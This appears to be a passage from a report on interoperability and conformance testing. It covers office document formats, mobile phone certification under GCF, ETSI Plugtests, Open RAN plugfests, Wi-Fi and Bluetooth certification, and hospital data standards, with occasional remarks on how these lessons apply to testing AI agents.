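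A larger comparison involved office documents. Governments had begun to favour two open formats, the OpenDocument Format (ODF) and Microsoft's Office Open XML (OOXML), so that they could switch suppliers. In *Lost in Translation*, Shah and Kesan (2008) tested whether switching worked, and they published a fuller version in 2012. They made five test documents containing ordinary features such as tables, images, footnotes and tracked changes. They created the ODF files in OpenOffice.org and the OOXML files in Microsoft Word, the leading program for each format. They opened the files in other word processors and gave a point for each feature that came through correctly. If a program could save in the format, they also saved the file from it and reopened that copy in the original program.

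For ODF, Microsoft Word 2007 scored 95% on reading the files, WordPerfect and KOffice 80%, Google Docs 78% and AbiWord 32%. For OOXML, a version of OpenOffice.org scored 97%, WordPerfect 77% and Apple's TextEdit 35%. The weakest programs lost whole tables, comments and images. Only programs that shared code or came from the same company scored perfectly when a file went from one to the other and back. Even StarOffice, which was built from the same code as OpenOffice.org, gave one document a different number of pages.

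The scores do not separate broken rules from missing features, even for programs like TextEdit, which was never designed to handle images. The study also compared each program with the market leader instead of the standard, so a mistake in OpenOffice.org would have counted against every program that got the same point right. Its results are therefore weak evidence about products that have passed a conformance test. They do show that publishing a standard was not enough to make programs interoperate. WordPerfect did better with Microsoft's older DOC format, scoring 95%, although Microsoft had kept the exact specification private until shortly before the study. Vendors had had many years to make their programs work with Word's files, and that practice may have mattered more than an open specification.

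Shah and Kesan chose this approach partly because a proper conformance suite would have been so large. Rob Weir, who worked on ODF for IBM, estimated that its 700-page specification had about five testable statements per page and that each needed around four tests, for a total of 14,000. The same calculation for OOXML's 6,000 pages gives 120,000. Researchers at the University of Central Florida had started a suite for ODF, but more than 300 hours of work had produced only a few hundred tests. The ODF specification also had gaps. Microsoft's *Interoperability Challenges* reports that the company submitted 15 proposals to improve it, on matters such as numbering formats and which of two overlapping objects goes on top. Microsoft was backing the rival format and had a reason to stress ODF's faults, but its proposals concerned specific omissions that other vendors could check.

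### Why ETSI recommends both kinds of test

Interoperability tests have the opposite weakness. ETSI's *Interoperability Testing* includes a test of call transfer with three telephones. User B is talking to C, calls A, and then hangs up so that A and C can talk. The testers speak into each phone and answer yes-or-no questions about who can hear whom. While A and B are talking privately, C should not be able to hear them. The test shows that the feature works for its users, but the testers can't make one of the phones send a faulty message, and the same is true of any interoperability test.

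A mistake that both products share can also go unnoticed. Suppose the order standard required quantities in single items, but the programmers of Alder and Birch both worked in dozens. An order for ten dozen lamps would go through correctly between the two, but a third vendor's product that followed the standard would ship ten lamps.

A lenient product can also hide a fault in the software that connects to it. Castori and colleagues' software connected to one commercial product but not to another, and they found that the first had skipped a check on one of the values. They also reported that their messages were never long enough to need splitting and that their network never lost any data, so they learned nothing about how the products recovered from a loss. They concluded that conformance tests were still necessary because they can exercise mechanisms that products rarely use in practice.

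ETSI therefore recommends testing the parts for conformance first and then testing the whole system for interoperability. Several certification schemes follow that order, and mobile phone certification uses ETSI's conformance suites. ETSI's guide overstates the result when it says that the two kinds of test together provide "the guarantee of interoperation". Alder and Birch would have passed the conformance tests, and an interoperability test with a faster seller would not have revealed the double order. In September 2008, ITU also added two supplements on interoperability testing to its conformance series, according to its catalogue.

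Van der Veer and Wiles also describe a cheaper combination for large systems. Testers run an interoperability test from end to end while monitoring equipment checks messages at chosen points against the standard. This lets them catch an invalid message even if the call goes through. The same method would suit AI agents. An event host could check every message between two agents against the A2A specification while judging whether they completed the task. The host would still need a separate tester to send each agent malformed messages, because two agents that work correctly might never produce one.

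## Since 1991: Mobile phone certification and Plugtests

A phone has to work on networks its maker does not control, including many where its engineers have never tested it. The mobile industry therefore tests each model against the specification in a laboratory, tries it on live networks, and certifies it if it passes both. Vendors also meet at plugfests, often to try technologies that laboratories are only beginning to certify.

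### From type approval to a voluntary scheme

GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones, came into commercial use in 1991. A new phone model needed type approval, so it had to pass the tests in the regulations before it could go on sale. Operators also ran their own tests. Colin Hamling, who worked for the British operator Cellnet, recalls in GCF's *A Foundation for the Future* that these tests often suited the operator's home network and revealed much less about how a phone would behave abroad.

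Hamling also worked on an early network simulator for testing phones. When a phone and the simulator disagreed, either one could have been built on a misreading of the specification. The engineers couldn't settle the question by checking a reference implementation, a product everyone treats as the correct reading, because they had none.

In 1995 the European Community announced a new law, the R&TTE Directive, which ended this system. From April 2000 makers could declare for themselves that a phone met a short list of essential requirements, such as user safety and proper use of the radio spectrum. They no longer had to prove to a regulator that the phone worked with a network.

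This worried the operators, whose customers would blame them for dropped calls. Their trade body, the GSM Association, began work on a replacement in 1996, but a scheme run by operators alone turned out to be complicated and expensive. Manufacturers were glad at first to be rid of the old rules, but they came to support a replacement because they also stood to lose if phones no longer worked everywhere. On 24 August 1999, eight manufacturers and ten operators met in London and agreed on the principles of the Global Certification Forum (GCF).

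A decision in GCF needs a majority of the operators and a majority of the manufacturers, so neither side can outvote the other. At the start, the two sides also split the running costs equally. Operators wanted more tests, while manufacturers wanted to limit them to features in the specifications, and GCF agreed that every test must correspond to a requirement in a specification. Operators proposed that new tests become compulsory after two weeks and manufacturers proposed six months, and they compromised on 110 days.

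North American operators have a similar scheme, PTCRB, originally the PCS Type Certification Review Board. cetecom advanced's *GCF*, a page from a testing company, describes the two schemes as counterparts for the European and American markets. PTCRB issues a certificate, whereas GCF relies on a declaration by the maker. Some American operators kept their own requirements, and Verizon often retested phones in its own laboratories even if another operator had already tested them. In 2011, while moving to the global 4G standard, Verizon became the first US operator to join GCF. Chris Schmidt, who worked there at the time, told GCF that the change cut Verizon's certification costs significantly.

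### One phone through certification

A manufacturer that wants to certify a new 5G phone first needs a list of the tests that apply, which depends on the phone's features and frequency bands. Outside experts, which GCF calls Assessment Capable Entities, can help draw up the list.

The list comes from GCF's *work items*, each of which covers the tests for one feature or frequency band. *GCF Antenna Testing* (Nielsen, 2014) explains how a work item becomes a requirement. A member proposes it, a working group writes the description, and operators and manufacturers approve it together. Test companies then have to show that the tests run correctly on their simulators, a step GCF calls validation. The work item counts towards certification only after validation, so a new feature can reach the market before any test for it is compulsory.

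Most of the test cases come from 3GPP, the international partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks. Its engineers write the protocol tests in a later version of TTCN, the notation developed for OSI testing. The 3GPP test specifications grew from 645 pages for one release of the standards to 5,294 pages two releases later. GCF counted more than 9,000 separate test cases in 2024, or almost 75,000 counting each test once for every band or combination of bands. No phone needs all of them. GCF stopped repeating some tests across bands after its members recognised that the messages between a phone and a network are the same on every band.

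The manufacturer takes the phone to an accredited laboratory, which may be its own, where a simulator runs the tests and records a verdict for each one. The first certification, of the Nokia 6210 in May 2000, involved a lot of improvisation because the phones and the test equipment both behaved unexpectedly. Later, laboratories sometimes tested differently, so GCF brought in an independent consultant to study the variation and appointed a full-time quality manager in 2019.

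Field trials on live networks come next. The GSM Association's *GSM Certification Forum Program Overview* (1999) required them on at least five commercial networks per frequency band. GCF dates its real-world testing to 2007, when it adopted common trial specifications and a list of qualified networks. It made the trials compulsory for 4G devices in 2010.

When the laboratory work and trials are complete, the manufacturer puts the evidence in a *compliance folder*, has the results reviewed and declares the phone certified. GCF then adds the phone to a public list. Operators that belong to GCF can see more detail. Manufacturers share the results of optional performance tests with operators privately.

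The 1999 rules also covered complaints about a certified phone. The two companies first had to talk, and either could then ask for a test at an independent laboratory. GCF would note a failure on its website and withdraw the certificate if the problem was not solved within 90 days. An auditor also checked the manufacturer's quality system every year, which was an important safeguard because companies certified their own products.

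A phone rarely keeps the software that the laboratory tested, and repeating every test for every update would be far too expensive. PTCRB therefore has manufacturers submit a change to a certified device as an engineering change order, and a laboratory repeats the tests that the change could affect. Under GCF, the manufacturer remains responsible for its declaration and has to judge which results are out of date. Both approaches work because engineers can usually tell which parts of a phone an update changes. Sabine Dickhut, who manages GCF certification at the chip maker Qualcomm, expects that showing continued compliance will be harder for products that teach themselves. AI agents have the same problem even if they do not learn after release, because a new version of the underlying language model can change how an agent handles every task.

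### What a live network adds

Hajo Schulze, a long-serving GCF director, calls simulators clean environments and live networks dirty ones. A simulator is built to follow one interpretation of the specification. Live networks contain equipment from several suppliers, each with its own interpretation, and every operator chooses its own settings, so a phone that passed on the simulator can still fail there. Testing on five networks gives five chances to find such a fault, or fewer if some of them bought their equipment from the same supplier.

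The trials also show how a phone copes with conditions that are hard to reproduce on a bench, such as interference, crowded cells and movement between masts. This reasoning is sound, but the case for field trials in GCF's history is based on its engineers' experience and includes no figures for how many faults the trials find in phones that have passed laboratory tests.

Field trials can only cover features that some network already offers. New phones often had features that few networks supported, so test engineers had to travel long distances to find a suitable network, and GCF granted exemptions when none was ready. Similarly, a neutral host testing AI agents could check how a new agent delegates a task to existing agents, but not how it uses an ability that no other agent has yet.

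### Why manufacturers join a voluntary scheme

Participation in GCF has never been compulsory. The GSM Association's 1999 overview described it as "100% voluntary", and operators were free to buy phones without a certificate. In practice, the certificate is hard to avoid. Operators bought large numbers of phones to sell with their contracts, and a manufacturer without a certificate could expect each of them to ask for its own tests. Most operators accept a GCF certificate, so a manufacturer can test once. cetecom advanced calls certification "necessary" for the European market, though it sells the tests and so has an interest in saying so.

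One retailer's range supports the claim fairly well. Nielsen, who was GCF's operations manager, reported that GCF had certified 60 of the 69 devices (87%) on sale online at Carphone Warehouse, a large British phone retailer, in August 2013. Of the nine uncertified devices, five were iPhones and the other four were mostly cheap GSM phones. Carphone Warehouse was independent of the operators, so the certificate had spread beyond the phones that operators bought themselves.

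Apple belonged to GCF but did not certify its phones there. According to Nielsen, it ran all the tests and gave the results to each operator directly. Operators could hardly refuse to sell the iPhone, so Apple could deal with them one at a time. Small manufacturers lacked that power and gained much more from a certificate that everyone accepted. The largest AI developers might prefer Apple's approach, which would give buyers results from each developer's own tests instead of a common scheme.

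Asian markets put less pressure on manufacturers to certify. Danni Song of China Mobile told GCF in 2024 that certification was not yet mandatory in Asia, and that manufacturers there were joining because they wanted to export.

### Five days of testing in May 2026

ETSI has run Plugtests events since 1999. They are open to non-members, and vendors can bring anything from an early prototype to a finished product, according to ETSI's *Testing and interoperability*. One series covers "mission-critical" services, which give police, fire crews and railway staff push-to-talk calls, messages and video over 4G and 5G. The tenth event in the series took place at ETSI's headquarters in Sophia Antipolis, France, from 18 to 22 May 2026. It was free to attend, and the European Union and the European Free Trade Association paid part of the cost.

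Vendors prepared for months, registering in January and February and agreeing on the test plan in calls every two weeks (ETSI, 2026). In one test case from ETSI's *Plugtests scenarios for Mission Critical Services* (2023), a user starts an emergency group call, and in another, a user cancels an alert that someone else raised. The full collection now has 466 test cases, and vendors chose which ones to run in each session.

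From 23 March, vendors connected up to 36 laboratories to ETSI over secure links. They spent about five weeks connecting their equipment to each other's and to the test networks, then a week on trial runs. These early results did not count towards the final figures, so vendors could find and fix faults before the official tests began.

From Tuesday to Thursday of the event, ETSI's software chose some of the combinations at random, and vendors arranged their own sessions on Monday and Friday. A typical session lasted two hours and connected a server, two users' apps and a control-room console over a 4G or 5G network, all potentially from different companies. ETSI required each server to be tested with at least two different apps.

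The vendors ran the tests themselves and recorded one of three results: OK, not OK, or not applicable if one of the products lacked the feature. Every company in a session had to approve the report before it counted. Only those companies received the detailed results, and everyone had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The other participants saw running totals, and the public saw only combined figures. A vendor could therefore fail a test without its customers finding out, though any competitor in the session would know.

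### What failed, and what nobody tested

Vendors ran 356 tests in 112 sessions, and 328 of them passed, a success rate of 92.1%.

| Part of the event | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Services over 4G | 161 | 10 |
| Services over 5G | 135 | 14 |
| Links to older TETRA radio systems | 11 | 1 |
| Multicast (one transmission to many users) | 21 | 3 |
| Links between two vendors' servers | 0 | 0 |

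Test group 7.14 accounted for 15 of the 28 failures. About 14% of the tests in that group failed, compared with 5% of the rest, and a single case failed in 7 of its 37 runs. The report does not give the reasons for any failure, since those details belong to the vendors involved. Competitors take part because the details stay confidential.

Ten server vendors had said they supported links between servers, which matter when two emergency services use different suppliers, but the results contain no test runs for these links. Across the whole event, vendors never ran 91 of the 154 test cases in the results. They also tested only some of the possible combinations. The 22 servers and 17 apps on the list make 374 pairings, before counting networks and consoles, and 112 sessions with two apps each could cover at most 224 of them.

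Part of the problem was that engineers spent much of their sessions configuring apps by hand, because several vendors had set up their equipment incorrectly. Sessions with many vendors needed three or four hours instead of two. Some connections failed because the networks had different limits on packet size, although ETSI had warned participants about this in advance. An event for AI agents would probably lose time in the same way, setting up accounts, permissions and access to tools before the agents could exchange useful messages.

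The vendors also found nine errors or gaps in the standards, which ETSI passed on to 3GPP. One table gave the number of a data field as 24 in decimal but 23 in binary, so two programmers could both follow the table and build incompatible products. In another case, the specification did not say how an app should reply to a request to set up location reports. These faults closely resemble the ambiguities that Postel corrected after the first TCP bake-offs.

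### Reading a 92% success rate

The rate covers only tests that vendors chose to run, on products they chose to bring and had spent weeks preparing. ETSI credits the preparation for part of the result. The rate also leaves out every test that the vendors marked as not applicable. Suppose two companies plan ten tests, of which six pass, one fails and three need a feature that one product lacks. The success rate is six out of seven, or 86%, but a customer who needed everything in the ten tests to work would find that only six did.

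Comparisons between events are also hard to interpret. SAMENA Council's *SAMENA Daily News* reported a rate of 97.6% for an earlier event with more than 1,300 tests. The tenth event used newer releases of the standards and added harder tests, so its lower rate does not mean the products had got worse. A rising rate would not prove much either, because vendors could raise it by running easier tests.

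ETSI stated that it had certified no products or vendors at the event, but a vendor can still use its attendance in marketing. TASSTA, which has attended all ten events, announced that ETSI had officially confirmed that its product "was tested for interoperability" with other vendors' products. That is accurate, but it leaves out whether the product passed, and a customer may not notice the omission. Organizers of similar events for AI agents would need to decide what participants may say about them afterwards.

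*Mission Critical Standardization* (Vialen, 2025) shows a workflow that runs from 3GPP's specifications through implementations and Plugtests to certification by GCF. GCF certified its first mission-critical app in July 2024. This took years, partly because test companies had committed their resources to 5G and were reluctant to build equipment for a much smaller market. Tero Pesonen of the Critical Communications Association, which worked with GCF on the scheme, recalls that once one company had agreed, the others quickly followed.

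### From the plugfest to the live network

Open RAN is a newer attempt to let operators mix suppliers in the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator's core systems. Traditional suppliers sell the components of this network as one package. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, publishes specifications for the connections between components, so that an operator can buy the radio from one company and the software that controls it from another. The alliance holds plugfests in laboratories around the world to check that products from different companies work together.

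The spring 2026 O-RAN plugfest involved 31 organisations in nine laboratories, down from 69 in 19 laboratories a year earlier and 115 in 28 laboratories in autumn 2024. *O-RAN PlugFest Spring 2026* (2026), a blog post, interprets the decline as a deliberate move towards fewer and harder tests. The tests did become more ambitious, but the post offers no evidence that the alliance planned the decline, and some vendors may have lost interest.

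One of the harder tests was of massive MIMO, in which a radio with dozens of antennas steers its signal towards individual users. Traditional suppliers have spent a decade refining how their own radios and software do this together. The plugfest showed that components from different vendors could also do it in a laboratory, but it did not show that they did it as well. Operators need to know how the equipment performs with real traffic and interference, and whether it can meet the service commitments they have made to customers.

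The laboratories try to be realistic, but their tests still differ from field conditions. EANTC's *O-RAN Alliance Global PlugFest Spring 2026 at i14y Lab* (2026) describes a test that joined equipment from SRS and Fujitsu into a complete chain, but with an emulated core network instead of an operator's own. An emulated core is easier to control and repeat, but it hides the faults that mobile operators look for in field trials. According to the blog post, the spring 2025 event reported energy savings of 25% to 30% from software that switches off equipment when demand is low. The alliance still has to show that these savings hold when traffic is less predictable than in a laboratory.

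Calnex Solutions (2026), which sells test equipment, says that products too often pass limited tests with a single vendor and then fail in multi-vendor networks. It has an interest in more testing, but its complaint matches the reason for GCF's field trials. Some organisers have started to publish what did not work. Fraunhofer HHI's *First xG-ALOE Plugfest demonstrates interoperability and technical maturity* describes an Open RAN event for private 5G networks whose participants documented the technical limits they found so that others could work on them.

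No traditional supplier took part in the spring 2026 plugfest, though the large ones help write the alliance's specifications. Like Cisco at the later Interop shows, they have little to gain from an event that helps smaller rivals. An operator deciding whether to switch therefore has no neutral comparison of the new equipment with the system it already runs.

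## Since 1999: Wi-Fi and Bluetooth certification, and the faults that get through it

Mobile operators bought phones in bulk and could reject a model without a certificate, but nobody had that power over wireless network equipment. Offices and households chose their own laptops, network cards and access points (the base stations that link wireless devices to a wired network), and they could not easily check whether different brands worked together. The makers responded with a logo that a product could carry only after passing tests.

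### Two radio methods and a new name

By 1999 companies had been selling wireless local networks for about ten years, but products from different vendors seldom worked together, as Abramowitz (2019) recalls in *Wi-Fi Alliance, then and now*. The industry was shipping fewer than a million devices, nearly all to businesses. The engineering association IEEE had published a standard, 802.11, in 1997, but it allowed two different ways of using the same radio band. Frequency-hopping products kept switching channels, while direct-sequence products spread their signal across a single wide channel, so the two kinds could not communicate.

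The WLI Forum, a vendors' group, made an early attempt at certification in April 1999 and planned to certify products using both types of 802.11 radio (*Wireless LAN Interoperability Forum Establishes Industry's First IEEE 802.11 Standard Interoperability Certification*, 1999). A University of New Hampshire laboratory had already been testing vendors' products together, but customers had no independent information about which ones worked together.

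In August 1999 3Com, Aironet, Intersil, Lucent, Nokia and Symbol formed a second group, the Wireless Ethernet Compatibility Alliance (WECA). It had a narrower target, certifying only the new, faster version of the standard, 802.11b, which did not include frequency hopping. It invented the name Wi-Fi, which was easier for customers than "IEEE 802.11b". Each founder had a seat on the board, the group had one paid technical director, and contractors ran the laboratory tests. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *WECA Issues First Round of Wi-Fi Certification* (2000), products with the logo would "work together out of the box". WECA later renamed itself the Wi-Fi Alliance, and it has issued more than 85,000 certifications since 2000, according to its profile in FTTH Conference's *Wi-Fi Alliance*.

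WECA began testing 802.11a products, which used a different radio band, only after they had been on sale for several months. Its chairman, Dennis Eaton, explained in InternetNews' *802.11a Certification Testing Underway* that WECA first needed several products based on more than one chipset, the set of chips that runs the radio. The IETF asked for two independent implementations for the same reason.

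### How a product earns the logo

The Alliance writes test plans for selected groups of features rather than for the whole of 802.11, and vendors can certify a product for different groups at different times. One programme covers a generation of the radio technology, such as Wi-Fi 6, and others cover extras such as WPA3 (the current security method) or direct connections between two devices. Two products can therefore both carry the logo although only one has passed the WPA3 tests.

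The Alliance also decides which options become compulsory. Products certified for Wi-Fi 7, a programme launched in January 2024, must use WPA3, according to *Wi-Fi 7 and WPA3 Security Compatibility* (2026) from CableLabs, the cable industry's research laboratory. The Alliance has sometimes added features to its tests before the IEEE finished the standard, as it did with two replacements for the original Wi-Fi encryption, which researchers broke around 2001. Garcia (2009), in *eWEEK at 25*, credits this early testing with ending late squabbles among the developers and getting the fixes to customers sooner.

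Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification Process Overview* (2020) describes how a company gets a product certified, such as a laptop with a new radio. The company applies to the Alliance for an identification number, chooses an authorised laboratory, and sends two samples with their software and passwords. The laboratories are independent companies whose staff the Alliance has trained. The laptop maker's engineers may watch the tests but may not change anything once testing starts.

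The laboratory tells the maker and the Alliance the overall result within one business day. The maker then gets a confidential report on every test, including the speed the laptop reached and the speed it needed to pass, and the laboratory can add recordings of the messages behind a failure. A maker that fails can change the product and retest it as often as it likes, paying each time. Alliance staff review a successful result and grant the certificate. The public can look up certified products, except those a maker asks to keep off the list, but cannot see who failed.

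The samples have to work with a *test bed*, a fixed set of approved equipment. For Wi-Fi 7 it comes from Broadcom, CommScope Ruckus Networks, Intel, MaxLinear, MediaTek and Qualcomm, according to coverage of the launch by Wi-Fi Alliance (2024). Using six vendors is better than using one, because a product that relies on one vendor's quirks will probably fail to work with another's equipment, but it also gives the chosen vendors' products some influence over what counts as correct. The six are still a tiny sample. If each of the 85,000 certifications covered a different design, there would be about 3.6 billion pairs to test. The Alliance nevertheless defines its certificate as a statement that a product "will work with other Wi-Fi CERTIFIED products".

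No law requires vendors to certify their products. Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification* explains that service providers and company IT managers ask for certified products because they expect fewer support calls. Ordinary shoppers, who know less about 802.11 than IT managers do, also see the logo.

### Lighter tests for copies

Most new products reuse a radio design that has already passed, and the Alliance charges them with fewer tests. It offers three routes:

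| Route | For which products | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| FlexTrack | New designs built from the ground up | Full, at an authorised laboratory |
| QuickTrack | Products with limited changes to a component that has passed full testing | A subset, which the maker's own approved laboratory can run |
| Derivative | Copies of a certified product, such as several laptop models with one chipset | None |

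Nordic Semiconductor's *Wi-Fi certification paths* describes QuickTrack as a way to cut the cost and time of certification. Under the derivative route, the maker may change only things that do not affect Wi-Fi, such as the colour of the case. This is reasonable because the chipset and its software largely determine how a laptop behaves on a wireless network.

Developers of AI agents would probably ask for a similar route, since many agents run on the same few language models, but a shared model is a weaker reason to skip tests. Two agents on one model can have different instructions, tools and permissions, which can determine whether an agent accepts a task or spends money on it. A host could let a copy skip the tests of message formats if it used the same software library, but would have much less reason to let it skip tests of how the agent handles a task.

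### Bluetooth: the maker declares its features

Bluetooth connects devices such as a phone and a headset over short distances. The Bluetooth Special Interest Group (SIG), an association of companies, owns the specifications, and Bluetooth SIG's *Quick Start Guide* (2025) states that all Bluetooth products must qualify. The licences that let members use Bluetooth's patents and name include the qualification process, which gives the SIG more leverage than a voluntary logo would.

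In June 2024 the Bluetooth SIG issued its first new qualification rules in ten years, and it revised them in July 2025. A further version took effect on 11 May 2026. Allion (2026), a test laboratory, describes it as clarifications that keep the structure of the process. The steps below come from the July 2025 version, the *Qualification Program Reference Document* (Bluetooth SIG, 2025).

A company with a new headset first fills in a form listing every feature the headset supports. The form serves the same purpose as the questionnaire in OSI testing. The SIG's online tool checks that the answers are consistent. If the company lists a feature that depends on another, it must list both. The tool then uses the form to generate a test plan.

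A company must have the radio and the lowest layers of software tested at an accredited facility, which can be its own. It may run the other tests itself. It has to pass every compulsory test, except for a few where an inconclusive verdict is enough. If a test contains an error, the company can get a waiver, which then applies to every member that meets the same error.

The SIG's own tester for the upper layers of software is the Profile Tuning Suite (PTS), a Windows program that acts as the other device in the connection through a small radio plugged into the computer. Members can download it free but need a suitable radio, according to Bluetooth SIG's *Profile Tuning Suite (PTS)*. Engineers usually operate it by hand. The developers of auto-pts, software that runs it automatically, report that they cut testing for two operating systems from two months of one person's work to 15 hours, covering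 more than 630 test cases. A similar reduction would matter a great deal for agents, whose developers might want to repeat the whole suite at every update.

PTS tests conformance. The test plan adds interoperability tests only when a company adds or changes certain layers. The rules also include extra interoperability tests for situations that have "no direct specification reference", which check something users need but the specification does not require. The SIG recommends these tests but does not require them, so two headsets could both qualify even though one would fail the extra tests.

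A company that uses an already qualified design unchanged in its product needs no tests, and the process can take as little as ten minutes, according to the guide. If it changes the design but not the list of features, it uses "good engineering practices" to decide which tests to repeat. Bluetooth SIG's *Dues and fees* (2026) sets the price at $12,000 for each new design, or $6,000 for members that pay for a higher membership level. A company that fails an audit and doesn't fix the problems within 45 days pays a further fee.

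The tests change along with the specifications. Bluetooth SIG's *Test Case Reference List (TCRL)* shows four new lists of tests in 2026. The latest, for version 7.0 of the core specification, came out on 3 November 2026 and becomes compulsory on 1 February 2027. Customers can look up a qualified product's name, model and maker, but only SIG members, including the maker's competitors, can see which features the maker declared.

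### Private tests of unreleased products

Members can also test their implementations against each other's at UnPlugFests, which Bluetooth SIG usually holds three times a year in different cities. The events are held in a neutral conference space, closed to the public, and every participant accepts a confidentiality agreement. An event typically brings together more than 225 people and nearly 150 devices, many of them prototypes. As at the bake-offs, the admission rules favor people who can fix problems on the spot. The SIG admits members who are developing their own implementation and can do this, but not resellers or distributors. One attendee, quoted in the SIG's own publicity, said, "We found bugs we didn't even know existed."

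The organisers match companies whose products complement each other, and the two sides decide what to test. A May 2025 event in Shenzhen was free to join (Bluetooth SIG, 2025). Bluetooth SIG's *UnPlugFest 60* reports that 60 companies spent more than 1,370 hours testing 130 platforms at an earlier event. Those platforms make 8,385 pairs, so at one hour per pair the companies could have tested about 16% of them. The real gap is smaller because some pairs, such as two headsets, have little need to connect, but no company tested with every other.

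Bluetooth SIG's *Member Event Participation Agreement* (2019) keeps test results confidential to the SIG and its members, and prototypes confidential to the companies that brought them. Participants may not use the event, or anything they learn there, to advertise a product. This rule is stricter than ETSI's practice, which left TASSTA free to publicise its attendance. The SIG also limits its liability to the fee a member paid or $100, whichever is greater. That limit is enough for headsets, but a host that connected agents able to make payments would have to consider more carefully who bears the loss if a test goes wrong.

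The Wi-Fi Alliance now also runs its own test events, where it says more than 100 member companies have tested over 450 finished devices since September 2023. One event, on battery-powered devices, led to changes in a certification programme. For an event on Wi-Fi 7, the Alliance ruled out pass/fail criteria and performance comparisons, and put problems that members had reported from real networks on the agenda. Vendors have less to fear from such an event than from a certification test, and the Alliance learns what its certification tests miss.

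### Updates that broke certified products

The oldest well-described fault appeared within a year of the first Wi-Fi certificates. In December 2000, Garcia was testing 802.11b network cards and access points for a computer magazine and kept getting puzzling results. Most of the products had been certified, but Garcia found that some had stopped working with other brands after an upgrade to their firmware, the software inside the device.

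The laboratories had correctly tested the software the vendors sent them, but a couple of vendors then replaced it. Garcia thought enforcement after certification was "a little lax" and did not name the vendors or describe how they repaired the products.

By 2020 the Alliance's rules required a maker to record software revisions and to retest after a "material" change. The maker has to judge whether a change is material, much as phone manufacturers do under GCF.

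### Old devices that misread a longer list

The second fault appears when a household replaces its access point with a Wi-Fi 7 model and some older devices can no longer connect. CableLabs described it in August 2026, when operators were getting more calls about it.

An access point announces its network several times a second in a short message called a beacon, which lists the security methods it accepts. Many older devices support only WPA2, the method before WPA3. To serve both older and newer devices, an access point can run in *transition mode* and list the two methods together. The specification requires a WPA2 device to pick the entry it recognises and ignore the rest, but some devices misread the unfamiliar entries and fail to connect.

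The problem seems to get worse as the list of login methods gets longer. Conference slides by mrncciew (2026) on the version for company networks report that such failures are not very common when the list has two methods. Wi-Fi 7 adds more entries to the list. CableLabs also asks device makers to check that their products can handle longer beacons.

CableLabs does not explain why testing missed this, but the order of events suggests a reason. A laboratory testing a WPA2 device would have used the access points of the day, whose lists contained only entries the device knew, so the test would not have shown whether the device followed the rule about ignoring unknown entries. A conformance tester could have sent invented entries years before WPA3 existed and seen which devices failed.

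The Alliance could not repair millions of old devices, some of which no longer get updates, so it changed the access point. In *compatibility mode*, which mrncciew (2025) traces to version 3.4 of the WPA3 specification, the old list contains only WPA2, and the newer options go in a separate part of the beacon that old devices skip. But a Wi-Fi 7 phone that doesn't support the separate part reads only the old list, so it connects with WPA2 and at Wi-Fi 6 level. CableLabs calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because access point makers are waiting for phones to support the new part and phone makers are waiting for access points to use it.

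This fault may involve an uncertified product. The Wi-Fi 7 access point may well be certified, but CableLabs does not identify the devices that fail, and it mentions cheap implementations and abandoned software among the likely sources of trouble.

### Three certified devices and one setting

A user of Extreme Networks' support forum reported a different WPA3 failure in *WPA3 connection without transition mode* (2019). The user turned off transition mode on an access point, so that it offered only WPA3, and then could not connect any of three mobile devices that had passed the Alliance's WPA3 certification. Logs taken six days later showed a phone connected with transition mode on and no device connected with it off.

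One explanation is that the phone had been using WPA2 all along. Transition mode offers both WPA2 and WPA3, so a connection in that mode does not prove that WPA3 works. Similarly, a lenient product in the Swiss OSI tests hid a fault in the software connected to it. The logs are not enough to confirm or rule out this explanation, or to tell whether the phones, the access point or its settings were at fault. Turning transition mode back on restored the connection, but possibly with the older WPA2 security.

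This is one user's report, which is weak evidence of how often such things happen, and the user did not say whether the access point was certified. But Intuitibits, which makes Wi-Fi tools, says that even devices capable of WPA3 "don't always behave as expected" with a mixed list.

### What the tests leave out

| Cause | Example | Were the products certified? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later software update | 802.11b firmware, 2000 | Yes, before the update | Makers must retest after material changes |
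| Untested combination | WPA2 devices with Wi-Fi 7 access points | Not established for the older devices | A separate list for new options |
| Optional setting | WPA3 without transition mode, 2019 | The mobile devices were, by the user's account | Turn transition mode back on |
| Behaviour outside the certified subset | Moving between access points | Not stated | Interoperability events |

The categories overlap. The old WPA2 devices also broke a clear rule, and the 2019 failure may turn out to belong in another row.

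Roaming, or moving between access points, is the best example of the last category. A laptop carried down a corridor has to determine when to drop one access point and join the next. Wi-Fi Alliance invited members to a roaming event to see how their devices would behave outside the certification environment, with different roaming triggers and other optional features. It supplied more than 50 devices already in use in homes. Members could also return to issues from the previous roaming event, so some of those issues probably remained.

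Test beds also become outdated. Allion (2025) reported in October that the USB industry's standards body was replacing the Google Pixel 7a with the Pixel 10 in its interoperability tests for USB-C connections and charging. A charger that passed with the older phone may never have been tested with the newer one. The problem would be worse for AI agents, because the agents used as test partners could be out of date within months.

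It is harder to say how many faults get through. InternetNews' *The Testing Before the Test* quotes an older figure from the Alliance that 25% to 30% of products failed their first round of certification. This supports the use of laboratories, since they caught those faults, but the figure leaves out faults that customers found later. CableLabs mentions rising complaints but gives no number. With more than 23 billion Wi-Fi devices in use, a fault in one device in a thousand would affect more than 23 million.

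The events could in principle supply a failure rate, but their rules make this difficult. UnPlugFest results are confidential, and an event without pass/fail criteria has no failures to count. Wi-Fi Alliance (2024) began publishing the main findings of its events in June 2024, which helps engineers. ETSI goes a little further and publishes how many tests failed.

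## Since 1999: Connectathons for hospital systems

Hospitals run separate programs for admissions, laboratories, scans and prescriptions, which often come from different vendors and have to share data. Most of them use the same standards, DICOM for medical images and HL7 for messages about patients, orders and results. A program can still accept a message, file it and misread it without anybody noticing, which makes such errors harder to spot than a laptop's failure to join a wireless network.

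HL7 leaves many choices to each hospital. A message has a field for the laboratory test code, for example, but each hospital can use its own codes. Suppose Northside Hospital uses GLU for glucose in blood and Southside uses it for glucose in urine. If Northside sends Southside a blood result, the message is valid and Southside's system accepts it, but a doctor there reads it as a urine result.

Laboratories share a list of test codes, LOINC, but they don't always use it consistently. *Encoding laboratory testing data* compared how five US laboratories encoded 331 tests and found differences both within and between laboratories. The five were chosen for their superior computing, so ordinary laboratories may well do worse. *IHE cross-enterprise document sharing for imaging* therefore argues for testing whether two systems can exchange data, whether each can extract the information from a message,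 and whether it then acts on that information correctly.

### Profiles for one clinical task

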